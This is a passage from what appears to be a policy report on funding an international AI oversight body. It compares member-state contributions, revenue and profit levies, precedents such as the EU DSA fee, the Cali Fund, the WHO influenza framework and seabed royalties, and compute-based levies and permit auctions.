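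But under the scale, the United States and China would together pay 42 percent of the budget, and both have paid late. If they paid an AI oversight body nothing until October, while every other member paid in January, the body would spend $150 million and receive $116 million over the first nine months. It would therefore need a reserve of at least $34 million, or a sixth of its annual budget. The capacity-building fund would need $170 million. Most UN members do not pay on time, so a prudent reserve would be larger. A reserve would also cover only a delay. If the United States stopped paying permanently, the oversight body would lose $44 million a year.

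Lowering the ceiling to 10 percent would reduce this exposure, since no single government could then take away more than a tenth of the income. Germany's bill for the oversight body would be $15.7 million, slightly more than the $15.3 million it would pay if the United States never joined. Members like Germany would in effect be buying insurance against an American or Chinese withdrawal. They might refuse, since they would be subsidising the two countries that have the largest economies and most of the frontier developers.

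The other possible remedy is better payment rules. *Financing the United Nations* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists payment discipline and Article 19 among the matters that only member states can change. The states that would have to agree include those in arrears. A new organisation has an advantage because its founders can set strict terms before any member is in arrears: interest on late payments, a reserve that members fill on joining, and a sanction that takes effect after one year instead of two.

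Even strict terms bind only the states that join. The United States has not signed the September 2026 call for an international institution on frontier AI, and it is leaving existing bodies faster than it is joining new ones. The founders of an oversight body would be wise to plan on the contributions calculated without it, which are $15.3 million a year from Germany and $3 million from India, and to use any American contribution to lower every member's share later.

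## Levies and royalties on developers' revenue or profit

The companies that build AI could pay for its oversight more easily than most governments could. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of about $100 billion by July 2026. A levy of 0.2 percent of that revenue would cover the $200 million oversight body, and 1 percent would cover the $1 billion capacity-building fund.

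Governments could call a charge on developers' revenue or profit a levy, which needs no justification beyond its purpose, or a royalty, which is a payment for using something that other people have a claim to. The calculation is the same either way and depends mostly on what the percentage is applied to.

### Four bases

If r is the rate, R a company's total revenue, A its revenue from AI, P its profit and T a threshold, the possible bills are:

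- Total revenue: r × R
- AI revenue: r × A
- Profit: r × P, or nothing if the company makes a loss
- Windfall profit: r × (P − T), or nothing if profit is below T

Suppose four companies have to raise the oversight body's $200 million between them. A loss-making developer has revenue of $40 billion, all from AI, and loses $40 billion. A profitable developer has revenue of $59.5 billion, also all from AI, and makes $10 billion. A conglomerate has revenue of $400 billion, attributes $20 billion of it to AI and makes $120 billion. An open-weight developer publishes its models' weights, the numbers needed to run them, and earns $0.5 billion from hosting and support, at a small loss. For each base, the table gives the rate that raises $200 million and each company's bill in millions of dollars.

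| | Total revenue (0.04%) | AI revenue (0.17%) | Profit (0.15%) | Profit above $100 billion (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-making developer | 16 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| Profitable developer | 24 | 99 | 15 | 0 |
| Conglomerate | 160 | 33 | 185 | 200 |
| Open-weight developer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

For the capacity-building fund, every rate and every bill is five times as large.

Total revenue is the easiest base to check because it appears in audited accounts. But under this base, the conglomerate pays 80 percent of the levy while earning a sixth of the AI revenue, and most of its payment is on revenue unrelated to AI.

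Revenue from AI is closer to what people usually have in mind, but it is much harder to measure. If a company sells an office suite for $30 a month and the same suite with an AI assistant for $40, then $10 is AI revenue. If the company withdraws the cheaper version, this comparison is no longer possible. A tax authority could then use the price of a rival's stand-alone assistant, or split the revenue in proportion to computing costs, but the company would probably dispute either method. AI that makes advertisements more effective brings in revenue without being sold. A conglomerate can also give its assistant away and earn the money from other products, which a company that sells only AI cannot do. A cruder rule might work better, such as treating a fixed fifth of the revenue from any product that includes a large model as AI revenue.

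The open-weight developer pays almost nothing on any of the four bases, because other companies earn the money from its models. Charging the cloud companies that host the models would recover some of the lost revenue, but not from businesses that run the models on their own machines. There is a case for leniency on contributions to the capacity-building fund, since a free model already helps poor countries. The case is weaker for the oversight body, because its staff would have to test a free model as carefully as a paid one and nobody can recall the weights after release.

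Profit is the usual measure of what a company can afford. A 1 percent levy on revenue takes a fifth of the profit of a company with a 5 percent margin, but only a fortieth from one with a 40 percent margin. But the largest AI developers make little or no profit. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion in the same quarter. OpenAI would therefore pay nothing under a levy on profit.

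However, OpenAI's losses are not a strong argument against a levy on its revenue. A levy of 1% of the quarter's revenue would have been $100 million, which would have increased the company's $10.9 billion loss by less than 1%. A company that can raise enough money to cover a loss of that size can also pay the levy.

Profit also depends heavily on how it is defined. Anthropic told investors that it was profitable "on an adjusted basis" in the third quarter, with revenue of $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). A headline on 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. Adjusted figures usually leave out costs such as shares given to employees. Anthropic would therefore pay a profit levy under only one of these definitions, even if it made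 no attempt to book profits in a low-tax country.

### The rates that the two budgets need

Todd's figure of $100 billion is already out of date, since the annualized revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI total about $131 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's at about $81 billion at the end of October. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November.

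Including other developers would widen the base further. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. That total may count some money twice, for example when a customer pays for a coding tool and the tool's maker pays Anthropic for the model behind it. A levy on every company in the chain would also charge the same dollar twice, unless each company could deduct what it paid other developers, as in a value-added tax.

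| Base | Revenue a year | Oversight body | Capacity-building fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, July 2026 | $100 billion | 0.20% | 1.00% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, October and November 2026 | $131 billion | 0.15% | 0.76% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, third-quarter revenue times four | $107 billion | 0.19% | 0.93% |
| Whole generative AI market | $200 billion | 0.10% | 0.50% |

On the $131 billion base, Anthropic would pay $124 million toward the oversight body and $618 million toward the fund. OpenAI would pay $76 million toward the oversight body and $382 million toward the fund.

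The first two rows use annualised revenue, which companies calculate by scaling up a recent month or quarter. OpenAI adds its active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products. Landymore reported that in October OpenAI gave a figure of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. A 0.2 percent levy on $20 billion raises $40 million, so an oversight body that had budgeted on the earlier figure would have lost a fifth of its income. A levy should therefore use audited revenue for a completed year. It would also need a rule for sales through cloud providers, where a developer may record either the customer's full payment or only its own share.

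Audited revenue has the opposite problem, because it lags behind a fast-growing company. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1,127 percent higher than a year before, which implies about $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. A levy for the quarter based on the previous year's accounts would have been about a twelfth of one based on current revenue. A rate that raised $200 million from a company growing this fast in one year would raise about $2.5 billion the next.

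An apportioned charge avoids most of this, because a wrong revenue figure only causes a dispute among developers over their shares, and the body still gets its $200 million. For an inspectorate with fixed costs, such a charge seems clearly better than a percentage of revenue. A percentage is better suited to a capacity-building fund, which could use the extra money in good years.

### The Windfall Clause

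A charge on windfall profit applies only once a company's profits become enormous. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, then mostly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any such profits. They envisaged a future in which one company's AI does a large share of the world's work, so they set the thresholds as fractions of world output. Their example schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. The middle column below converts the bands to dollars, assuming world output of $120 trillion a year.

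| Annual profit as a share of world output | Profit | Share of that band given away |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Below $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | $120 billion–1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10% | $1.2–12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with $2 trillion in profit would give away 1 percent of $1.08 trillion and 20 percent of $800 billion, or about $171 billion. At current profits, the clause yields very little. The hypothetical conglomerate, with $120 billion in profit, would owe nothing. A single company would have to make $140 billion for its contribution to cover the oversight body, and $220 billion to cover the capacity-building fund.

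The clause would be a contract that a company enters voluntarily and a court can enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that directors of American companies could lawfully sign it, because courts give directors wide discretion over corporate giving and the company would gain goodwill from governments, staff and the public. They also thought companies would agree more readily while the windfall was remote. A promise to give away a fifth of profits above $1.2 trillion costs a company almost nothing if it never expects to make that much.

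O'Keefe and colleagues answered several objections. A company could move its most valuable business to an affiliate that had not signed, so the contract would have to cover the whole group. A signatory might find it harder to raise capital than a rival that had not signed, which is partly why the rates start so low. Taxation would bind every company and let elected governments decide how to spend the money, but the revenue would normally benefit only the country that collected it, whereas the clause could benefit everyone.

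"The Windfall Clause" is less convincing on how to enforce the clause against a very powerful company. A company whose profit equalled a tenth of the world's output might be stronger than the court meant to hold it to its promise, and the clause matters most in that case.

No frontier developer seems to have adopted it. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares, of which the non-profit received about 26 percent. That stake is worth a great deal, but the limit on investors' gains disappeared when the company needed more capital. A company can rewrite such a voluntary promise unless an outsider has the right to enforce it.

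Timing is a more basic difficulty. The clause insures against one company becoming extraordinarily rich, and until that happens it cannot give an institution the steady budget it needs to hire staff next year. It could therefore only supplement one of the other charges.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Both companies have put forward ideas for taxing AI, some of which would raise much more than either reference budget. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the news site Axios in May 2025 that perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution. At its present revenue, Anthropic alone would pay $2.4 billion a year, twice the two reference budgets combined.

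Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collects policies for different degrees of job disruption. The milder policies include retraining grants and closing corporate tax loopholes. For larger shocks, it lists taxes on computing power or on tokens (the fragments of text that models process), value-added taxes, and national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic presents these as economists' ideas that deserve study and does not endorse a particular rate.

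In a personal essay, *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that the United States tax large companies at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares, and distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so it would owe $37.5 billion a year, nearly half its revenue. The bill is so large because market value reflects profits that investors expect decades from now. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI itself suggested relying more on taxes on capital and corporate income, considering taxes on automated labour, and creating a public wealth fund in which every citizen has a stake.

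All of these proposals send the money to a national government or its citizens, and none reserves a share for an international institution or for poorer countries. They are still useful evidence of what rate developers might accept. A developer whose chief executive has called 3 percent reasonable could not easily argue that 0.2 percent is ruinous. But a company willing to pay its own government may not be willing to pay a foreign body, and neither company has been asked to turn its proposal into a binding offer.

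### The EU's supervisory fee

The European Union already charges some technology companies for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses every month. Those services must assess the risks they create, commission independent audits and pay the Commission an annual fee (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

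The fee is an apportioned charge with a cap. The Commission first estimates its costs, which include investigations, monitoring, enforcement and databases, according to a memorandum by the European Commission. It then divides the total by number of users. With total cost C, a provider's users u, all providers' users U and worldwide net income N in the previous year, the fee is the smaller of

C × u / U and 0.05% × N

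If supervision cost €50 million, a provider with a fifth of the users would pay €10 million, provided its net income was at least €20 billion. The money counts as assigned revenue under the EU's financial rules, so the Commission can spend it only on this supervision, according to another European Commission (2023) memorandum.

The cap protects companies that cannot afford to pay. In its fee regulation, the European Commission based the cap on net income (revenue minus costs), partly with loss-making providers in mind. A provider with a loss pays nothing, however many users it has, and the other providers cover its share up to their own caps. Meta and TikTok complained that this burdened profitable companies and exempted loss-making rivals with large user bases, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*.

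Both companies sued over their fees for 2023, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them, on procedural grounds. The Commission had explained how it counted users in annexes to those decisions. According to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology law, the judges held that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a type of EU legislation that supplements a law and that the European Parliament and member states can block. They found no error in the duty to pay. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that the annulled decisions stayed in force for up to 12 months from when the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to correct the method. Meta expected to pay about €11 million for 2024.

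Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the judges did not settle whether the Commission could fairly rely on outside companies' data to count users. Companies have also gone to court over whether they belong on the list. Peers reports that Zalando and Amazon lost and have appealed. Stripchat lost in October 2026.

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine, so the supervisory fee now covers a frontier developer, OpenAI. If OpenAI's accounts for the relevant year show a net loss, its fee will be capped at zero.

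The same cap would leave an international AI body severely underfunded. At 0.05 percent of net income, developers would need combined profits of $400 billion to finance the oversight body and $2 trillion to finance the capacity-building fund. A few very profitable conglomerates would have to pay almost everything. A cap on revenue would suit AI better, because OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute even without profits. The founders of an AI body could otherwise copy the EU's method closely, if they wrote the formula, including the definition of AI revenue, into the treaty rather than leaving it to the secretariat.

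User numbers are a poor base for an AI levy, since a developer can train a dangerous model and run it internally without any users. The larger difference is in enforcement, because an international body would have no market of its own to close to developers that refused to pay. The EU can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law, and few platforms would give up the European market to avoid a fee of €11 million.

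### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund for genetic data was meant to work without such powers. Anyone can download genetic sequences from plants, animals and microbes for free from public databases, and drug, cosmetics and seed companies use them. At a UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, governments agreed that companies profiting from these data should pay into the fund, which supports conservation and the communities that protect nature.

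The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024) states that a company should pay 1 percent of its profit or 0.1 percent of its revenue if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Governments called these rates indicative, wrote "should" instead of the binding "shall", and only invited one another to encourage payment. A company that pays gets a certificate that frees it from further claims under the scheme for that year.

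The fund's designers mentioned the possibility of raising $1 billion a year, the same as the capacity-building fund's budget. By the end of 2025, one company, TierraViva AI in Britain, had paid $1,000, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reported that two more small companies had brought the total to $7,085 by October 2026, and that others had pledged $3,571.

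Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Pakhi Das of the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had passed or was discussing a law to encourage payment. Companies also want safeguards on how the fund spends their money, and assurance that national authorities will accept the certificate, so that they don't pay twice. The IFPMA, an industry federation, objects that the scheme overlaps with existing law and rests on a misunderstanding of how drug research uses the data.

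The reluctance may have been partly coordinated. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, found documents in which the IFPMA called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. A researcher involved in the negotiations told Carbon Brief that industry bodies may not want to set a precedent. If so, even a company that could easily afford 0.1 percent has a reason to refuse, because paying would help set that precedent. Several new AI levies on the same developers would meet the same resistance.

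Governments discussed the subject again at a conference in Yerevan in October 2026 and approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps both rates indicative and refers the open questions to a working group that reports to the next conference, in 2028. Until then, the fund can distribute money only if it reaches $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

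The two rates, 0.1 percent of revenue and 1 percent of profit, produce the same bill when profit is 10 percent of revenue. The governments did not settle which rate applies when the bills differ, so a company that is allowed to choose will pay the smaller one. Under an AI levy with the same rates, OpenAI and Anthropic would together pay $131 million a year if charged on revenue, about two-thirds of the oversight body's budget. If charged on operating profit, they would pay nothing on their third-quarter results.

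AI developers are in some ways easier to charge than the users of genetic data, because there are far fewer of them and their identities are well known. With genetic data, it is also hard to prove that a particular sequence contributed to a particular medicine. But the Cali Fund failed before proof became an issue, because companies lost nothing by not paying. The proposed Global Fund for AI, which would take donations from technology platforms, has the same weakness.

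### The influenza contribution

Companies pay voluntary international charges when they need something in return. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network of laboratories that collects influenza viruses from around the world, and manufacturers use the samples to update their vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu, objecting that companies were turning them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years of negotiation led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011.

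Under the framework, makers of influenza vaccines, drugs and tests that use the network pay WHO half of the network's running costs each year. Governments set this at $28 million, based on costs of about $56.5 million in 2010. The companies divide the sum by a formula based mainly on their sales of influenza products. WHO has collected most of the money in most years. It spends the money largely on laboratories, surveillance and planning in poorer countries, and keeps part in reserve for a pandemic. Companies that receive viruses with pandemic potential also sign contracts with WHO, in which a vaccine maker might promise a tenth of its pandemic vaccine, some of it free or at an affordable price.

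The framework is a resolution of WHO's members, not a treaty, so it has little more legal force than the Cali decision. Yet it has raised $28 million a year, while the Cali Fund raised $7,085 in 20 months. This is probably because vaccine makers depend on a working relationship with the network, while users of genetic data can download whatever they want. The sum is also modest and known in advance, and it helps fund a service that the payers use.

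An AI body would have to offer developers something they need as much as vaccine makers need viruses. Test results that many governments accepted could be worth paying for if they spared a developer from repeating the same evaluation in 20 countries. A shared record of serious incidents and attacks could be too. No international AI body offers either yet, and OpenAI and Anthropic can train and sell models without one. Even a close copy of the influenza scheme would raise too little if it stayed at the present $28 million, which is a seventh of the oversight body's budget and less than 3 percent of the capacity-building fund's.

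### Seabed royalties

Article 82 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is the nearest thing to a global royalty. A coastal state that allows oil, gas or mineral production on its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must pay a share of the value or volume to the International Seabed Authority, which passes it on to the convention's members. No payment is due for the first five years of production. The rate is 1 percent in the sixth year and rises by one point a year to 7 percent in the twelfth, where it stays. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral produced pays nothing.

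The rate applies to production rather than profit, so a company cannot avoid it by reporting less profit. At OpenAI and Anthropic's present revenue, the initial rate of 1 percent would raise $1.3 billion a year, enough for both reference budgets, and a rate of 7 percent would raise $9.2 billion. The five free years let a mining or oil company recover its investment before it pays. If that exemption applied to each AI model separately, it would cover nearly everything, because developers replace their models within months. If it applied to the company, Anthropic, which began selling its model Claude in 2023, would owe nothing until 2028.

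No state has yet had to pay, more than 40 years after governments signed the convention, because no project beyond the limit has started production. The Bay du Nord oil field off Canada may be the first to do so. Royalties on mining in the international seabed, which belongs to no country, have raised no money either. Governments agreed on the principle long before there was an industry to object, which made agreement easier, but they still have no experience of collecting the payments. AI developers already have large revenues and lobbyists, so a similar royalty on them would be harder to agree on but could raise money at once.

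The legal claim to royalties is much clearer for seabed mining than for AI. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the international seabed and its minerals the common heritage of mankind, so a miner takes something that already belongs to humanity. No treaty gives humanity a comparable title to AI, though some people argue that developers owe a debt to everyone whose writing trained their models.

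Even when legal title to a resource is clear, a company can seek permission to exploit it from a country outside the agreement. The United States never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, applied under American law to mine the international seabed without the International Seabed Authority's consent. An AI royalty that the United States had not joined would be easier to avoid, because OpenAI and Anthropic are already American companies and would not have to move.

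## Levies on computing power

Computing power needs chips, buildings and electricity, so it is harder to hide than revenue or profit, which a company's accountants can dispute or rearrange. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute's physical nature makes it easier to govern than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect a large data centre by its size and power use, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and developers can measure and report how much compute they use. A few companies also dominate several steps in the production of AI chips. The paper is about regulation, but tax authorities look for much the same properties in a tax base.

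Almost all the compute taxes under discussion are domestic. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for local, state and federal governments in the United States, including a tax on data centres' electricity and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). An international levy could tax the same things, but governments that do not trust one another would have to accept its measurements.

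### What to charge and who holds the meter

A levy could apply to chip purchases, the hours a chip runs, the operations in a training run, or a data centre's electricity use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they are to working, which shows how ready each of these is to serve as the base for a levy.

A levy is simplest to charge on sales, because the seller has an invoice and customs records cover chips that cross a border. Ansari rates the analysis of trade data as usable now, and a registry that follows each chip from the factory to the scrapyard as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering work but no new science. Belfield's plan for an agreement on chips includes such a registry, with a unique number for every advanced chip and random audits. The registry is feasible partly because fewer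 than two dozen factories could make chips of this class in 2023. A levy on sales would miss chips that a company designs for its own use. Google, for example, puts many of its own chips in its own data centres, so there is no sale price to tax. A charge on chips as they leave the factory would cover them, but Taiwan would then have to collect much of the money.

Cloud companies already record chip-hours (the number of chips a customer uses multiplied by the hours they run) for billing. These records are usable now, but each company's records cover only its own customers, and there are no billing records for companies that run their own chips. Ansari considers billing records well suited to national regulation but of limited use for verifying a treaty. Inspectors could instead count the chips in a building, and the levy could apply to every hour of the year, whether or not the chips were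 running. Physical inspection is also possible now, but it takes a lot of staff and cannot be continuous.

Training runs are closer to what regulators care about. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. But only the developer has a full record of a run, and the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures. An auditor could estimate the operations from chip-hours, but a chip might run at 30 or 50 percent of its top speed during training, and the higher figure gives an estimate two-thirds above the lower one. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, contains counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably interfere with them. Tamper-resistant counters still need research.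 Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years.

Electricity is the easiest to measure, because the utility has already installed a meter and has no reason to misreport its customer's use. Sites with their own generators would need a second meter. Inspectors can use infrared cameras to look for heat from undeclared sites. But a power meter cannot show what the electricity was used for. AI training, climate simulation and financial modelling can all draw high power for long periods, and no published study has measured how often a monitor would confuse them. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperating data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise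 the work.

### Rates for the oversight body

None of these bases has an official world total, so the rates here rest on rounded estimates:

- **Chip sales:** Nvidia's data-centre sales came to a little over $190 billion in the year to January 2026, so $200 billion is a cautious figure for the whole market.
- **Chip-hours:** Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that the world's AI chips were equal to more than 15 million H100s. If they ran half the time, they would supply about 66 billion H100-hours a year, which rent for roughly $2 each.
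- **Training runs:** The example assumes 20 large runs a year of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, each 25 times the size that Belfield gives for GPT-4. An H100 at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so each run would cost about $700 million at rental prices.
- **Electricity:** Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, cites estimates by the International Energy Agency of 415 terawatt-hours for all data centres in 2024 and 945 by 2030. Steady growth between the two gives about 545 in 2026.

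| Base | Size in a year | Rate that raises $200 million | Share of the payer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip at sale | $200 billion | 0.1% of the price | 0.1% |
| Chip-hour | 66 billion hours | 0.3 cents an hour | 0.15% of the rent |
| Training run | 10²⁸ operations | 2 cents per 10¹⁸ operations | 1.4% of the computing cost |
| Data-centre electricity | 545 million megawatt-hours | 37 cents per megawatt-hour | 0.7% of a power bill at $50 per megawatt-hour |

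For the capacity-building fund, every rate is five times as high. The levy on training runs is the largest as a share of the payer's cost because it applies to only $14 billion of spending. Most AI chips are used for smaller experiments or for running finished models, which a levy on large training runs does not cover.

The electricity rate applies to every data centre, including those that store email and stream films. If only AI sites paid, and they used a quarter of the power, the rate would have to be about $1.50 per megawatt-hour. *The Intelligence Dividend* (Valenti, 2026), a personal proposal to pay Americans a dividend from AI, works through a similar charge of $2 per megawatt-hour for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. At full size the campus would use nine to ten terawatt-hours a year, so the charge would be $18–20 million, about 4 percent of its power bill. One consortium owns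 the buildings, Crusoe operates them, Oracle supplies the chips and OpenAI rents the compute. Valenti would charge whoever holds the utility account and let the cost pass down through the rents, which avoids having to decide which of these companies is the "AI company".

Valenti puts the cost at 0.2 cents per chip-hour in one passage and about half a cent in another. The higher figure fits the campus better, because 1.2 gigawatts divided among 400,000 chips is 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and all other uses.

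A fixed rate per operation would soon raise far too much. The compute used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so the charge for a frontier run would quadruple every year. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030. At 2 cents per 10¹⁸ operations, the developer would owe $4 billion for that run alone, 20 times the oversight body's budget. Dividing the budget among developers in proportion to their compute would avoid this, as it would with a revenue levy. Measurement errors that changed every developer's compute figure by the same proportion would also leave their shares unchanged.

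### Raising money and slowing AI down

Some supporters of a compute levy want to raise money, while others want to reduce AI training. Avi-Yonah (2025) writes in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* that "the ideal regulatory tax raises zero revenue". A tax that completely stops an activity leaves nothing to tax. Gordon and Patel make the same point about current American proposals in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI.

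The 20 training runs show how this works. Without a levy, developers spend $14 billion a year on them. Assume that each 10 percent added to the cost reduces the amount of training by 5 percent of what it would have been. If t is the levy as a fraction of the cost, revenue is

$14 billion × t × (1 − 0.5t)

| Levy, as a share of computing cost | Training that remains | Revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
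| 1.4% | 99.3% | $195 million |
| 50% | 75% | $5.25 billion |
| 100% | 50% | $7 billion |
| 150% | 25% | $5.25 billion |
| 190% | 5% | $1.33 billion |
| 200% | 0% | $0 |

The assumption about how developers respond to the levy is a guess. If they cared less about cost, which seems likely while they are racing one another, revenue would still rise and then fall as the levy rate increased, but it would peak at a higher rate.

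A levy of 1.4 percent pays for the oversight body and deters almost nobody, so at that scale the goals of raising money and reducing training hardly conflict. A levy high enough to halve training would raise 35 times what the body needs. If founders used one levy for both purposes and funded the body from whatever it raised, the body's income would fall as training fell, even though it might need more inspectors to check that developers had really stopped. The body would also have a financial interest in the activity it was supposed to restrain.

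Apportionment keeps the income steady for longer. If only five of the 20 runs went ahead, each would owe $40 million instead of $10 million, and a single remaining run would owe the full $200 million. The levy therefore deters runs more strongly as their number falls, which the founders may or may not want. It would be safer to give the body a fixed sum from the levy and send any excess elsewhere, such as to the capacity-building fund.

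### The compute-tax debate of 2026

Compute taxes became a mainstream subject in spring 2026, mainly because of fears that AI would take jobs and reduce revenue from taxes on wages. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026) quotes Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, calling a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". The politician Andrew Yang wants the largest AI companies to pay more and the proceeds to go straight to the public, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting.

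Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, objected that AI already helps with drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. A tax on all computing would make these uses more expensive and might push American AI development overseas. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, also opposes the idea. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford would rather correct the existing tax system, under which a company that employs people pays more tax than one that does the same work with machines.

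Anton Korinek takes the threat to wages seriously, but in *The future of tax policy* (2026) he and Lee Lockwood compared a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They are more sympathetic to taxing the AI services that consumers buy. The computer scientists Irwin, Wu and Barez also favour taxing use, and in *Position* (2026) they propose a surcharge on the tokens that consumers pay for. They think a tax on computing operations would be just as easy to audit but more likely to hold back innovation.

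Albrecht, an economist, gives the fullest theoretical case against taxing compute. A result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees holds that governments should tax what people consume rather than the inputs to production. Compute is an input to more and more products, so a tax on it spreads through the economy and reduces total output. Albrecht adds that the benefits of cheaper computing spill over to other companies, which might justify a subsidy.

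Much of this argument concerns a tax large enough to replace taxes on wages or to pay everyone an income. Korinek expects a compute tax to "raise a little bit of money", with no significant impact by that standard, but an oversight body needs only a little money. Albrecht notes that the economic damage from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so a 0.1 percent levy on chips would do about a ten-thousandth of the damage of a 10 percent levy. Critics prefer alternatives such as a broad tax on consumption or reform of taxes on capital, but these are available only to national governments. An international body has to choose among narrow charges or ask its members for money.

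Albrecht's objection about definitions is harder to answer, because it applies whatever the tax rate. Legislators have to specify whether taxable compute includes a graphics chip that renders a video game, or a laptop that runs a small model. Companies can relabel their work to avoid a narrowly defined tax, while a broad definition covers everything with a processor. Every exemption also attracts lobbyists. A size threshold removes most of the difficult cases, and Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from compute governance.

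### Auctioning permits to train

In an article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph suggests a cap-and-trade system for AI training, based on the EU's carbon market, which began in 2005. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute that developers may use for them in a given period. Developers would have to buy permits for that compute, and could trade them.

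The permits would be weighted by risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and set a multiplier for the permits it needs. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would need permits for half that amount with a multiplier of 0.5 and for twice that amount with a multiplier of 2, so better safeguards would save a developer money. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules, and groups of countries could agree to recognise one another's audits. Christoph would spend the auction revenue on audit capacity and evaluation infrastructure in countries that lack them.

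An auction of permits fixes the quantity of training and lets the price vary, while a levy does the opposite. On the assumptions in the table above, a cap at 75 percent of unrestricted training would raise the same $5.25 billion as a levy of 50 percent. But if the regulator set the cap above what developers wanted to use, the permits would be worthless and the auditors would have no income. The EU issued too many permits in the early years of its carbon market, and their price crashed. A minimum price would help, since at 2 cents per 10¹⁸ operations the auction would raise $200 million as long as developers bought permits for all 20 runs.

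The multiplier would also give evaluators a reason to find risks if they were paid from the auction proceeds. A developer with a good rating needs fewer permits, so the auction probably raises less. The scheme could avoid this by paying evaluators from a fixed budget.

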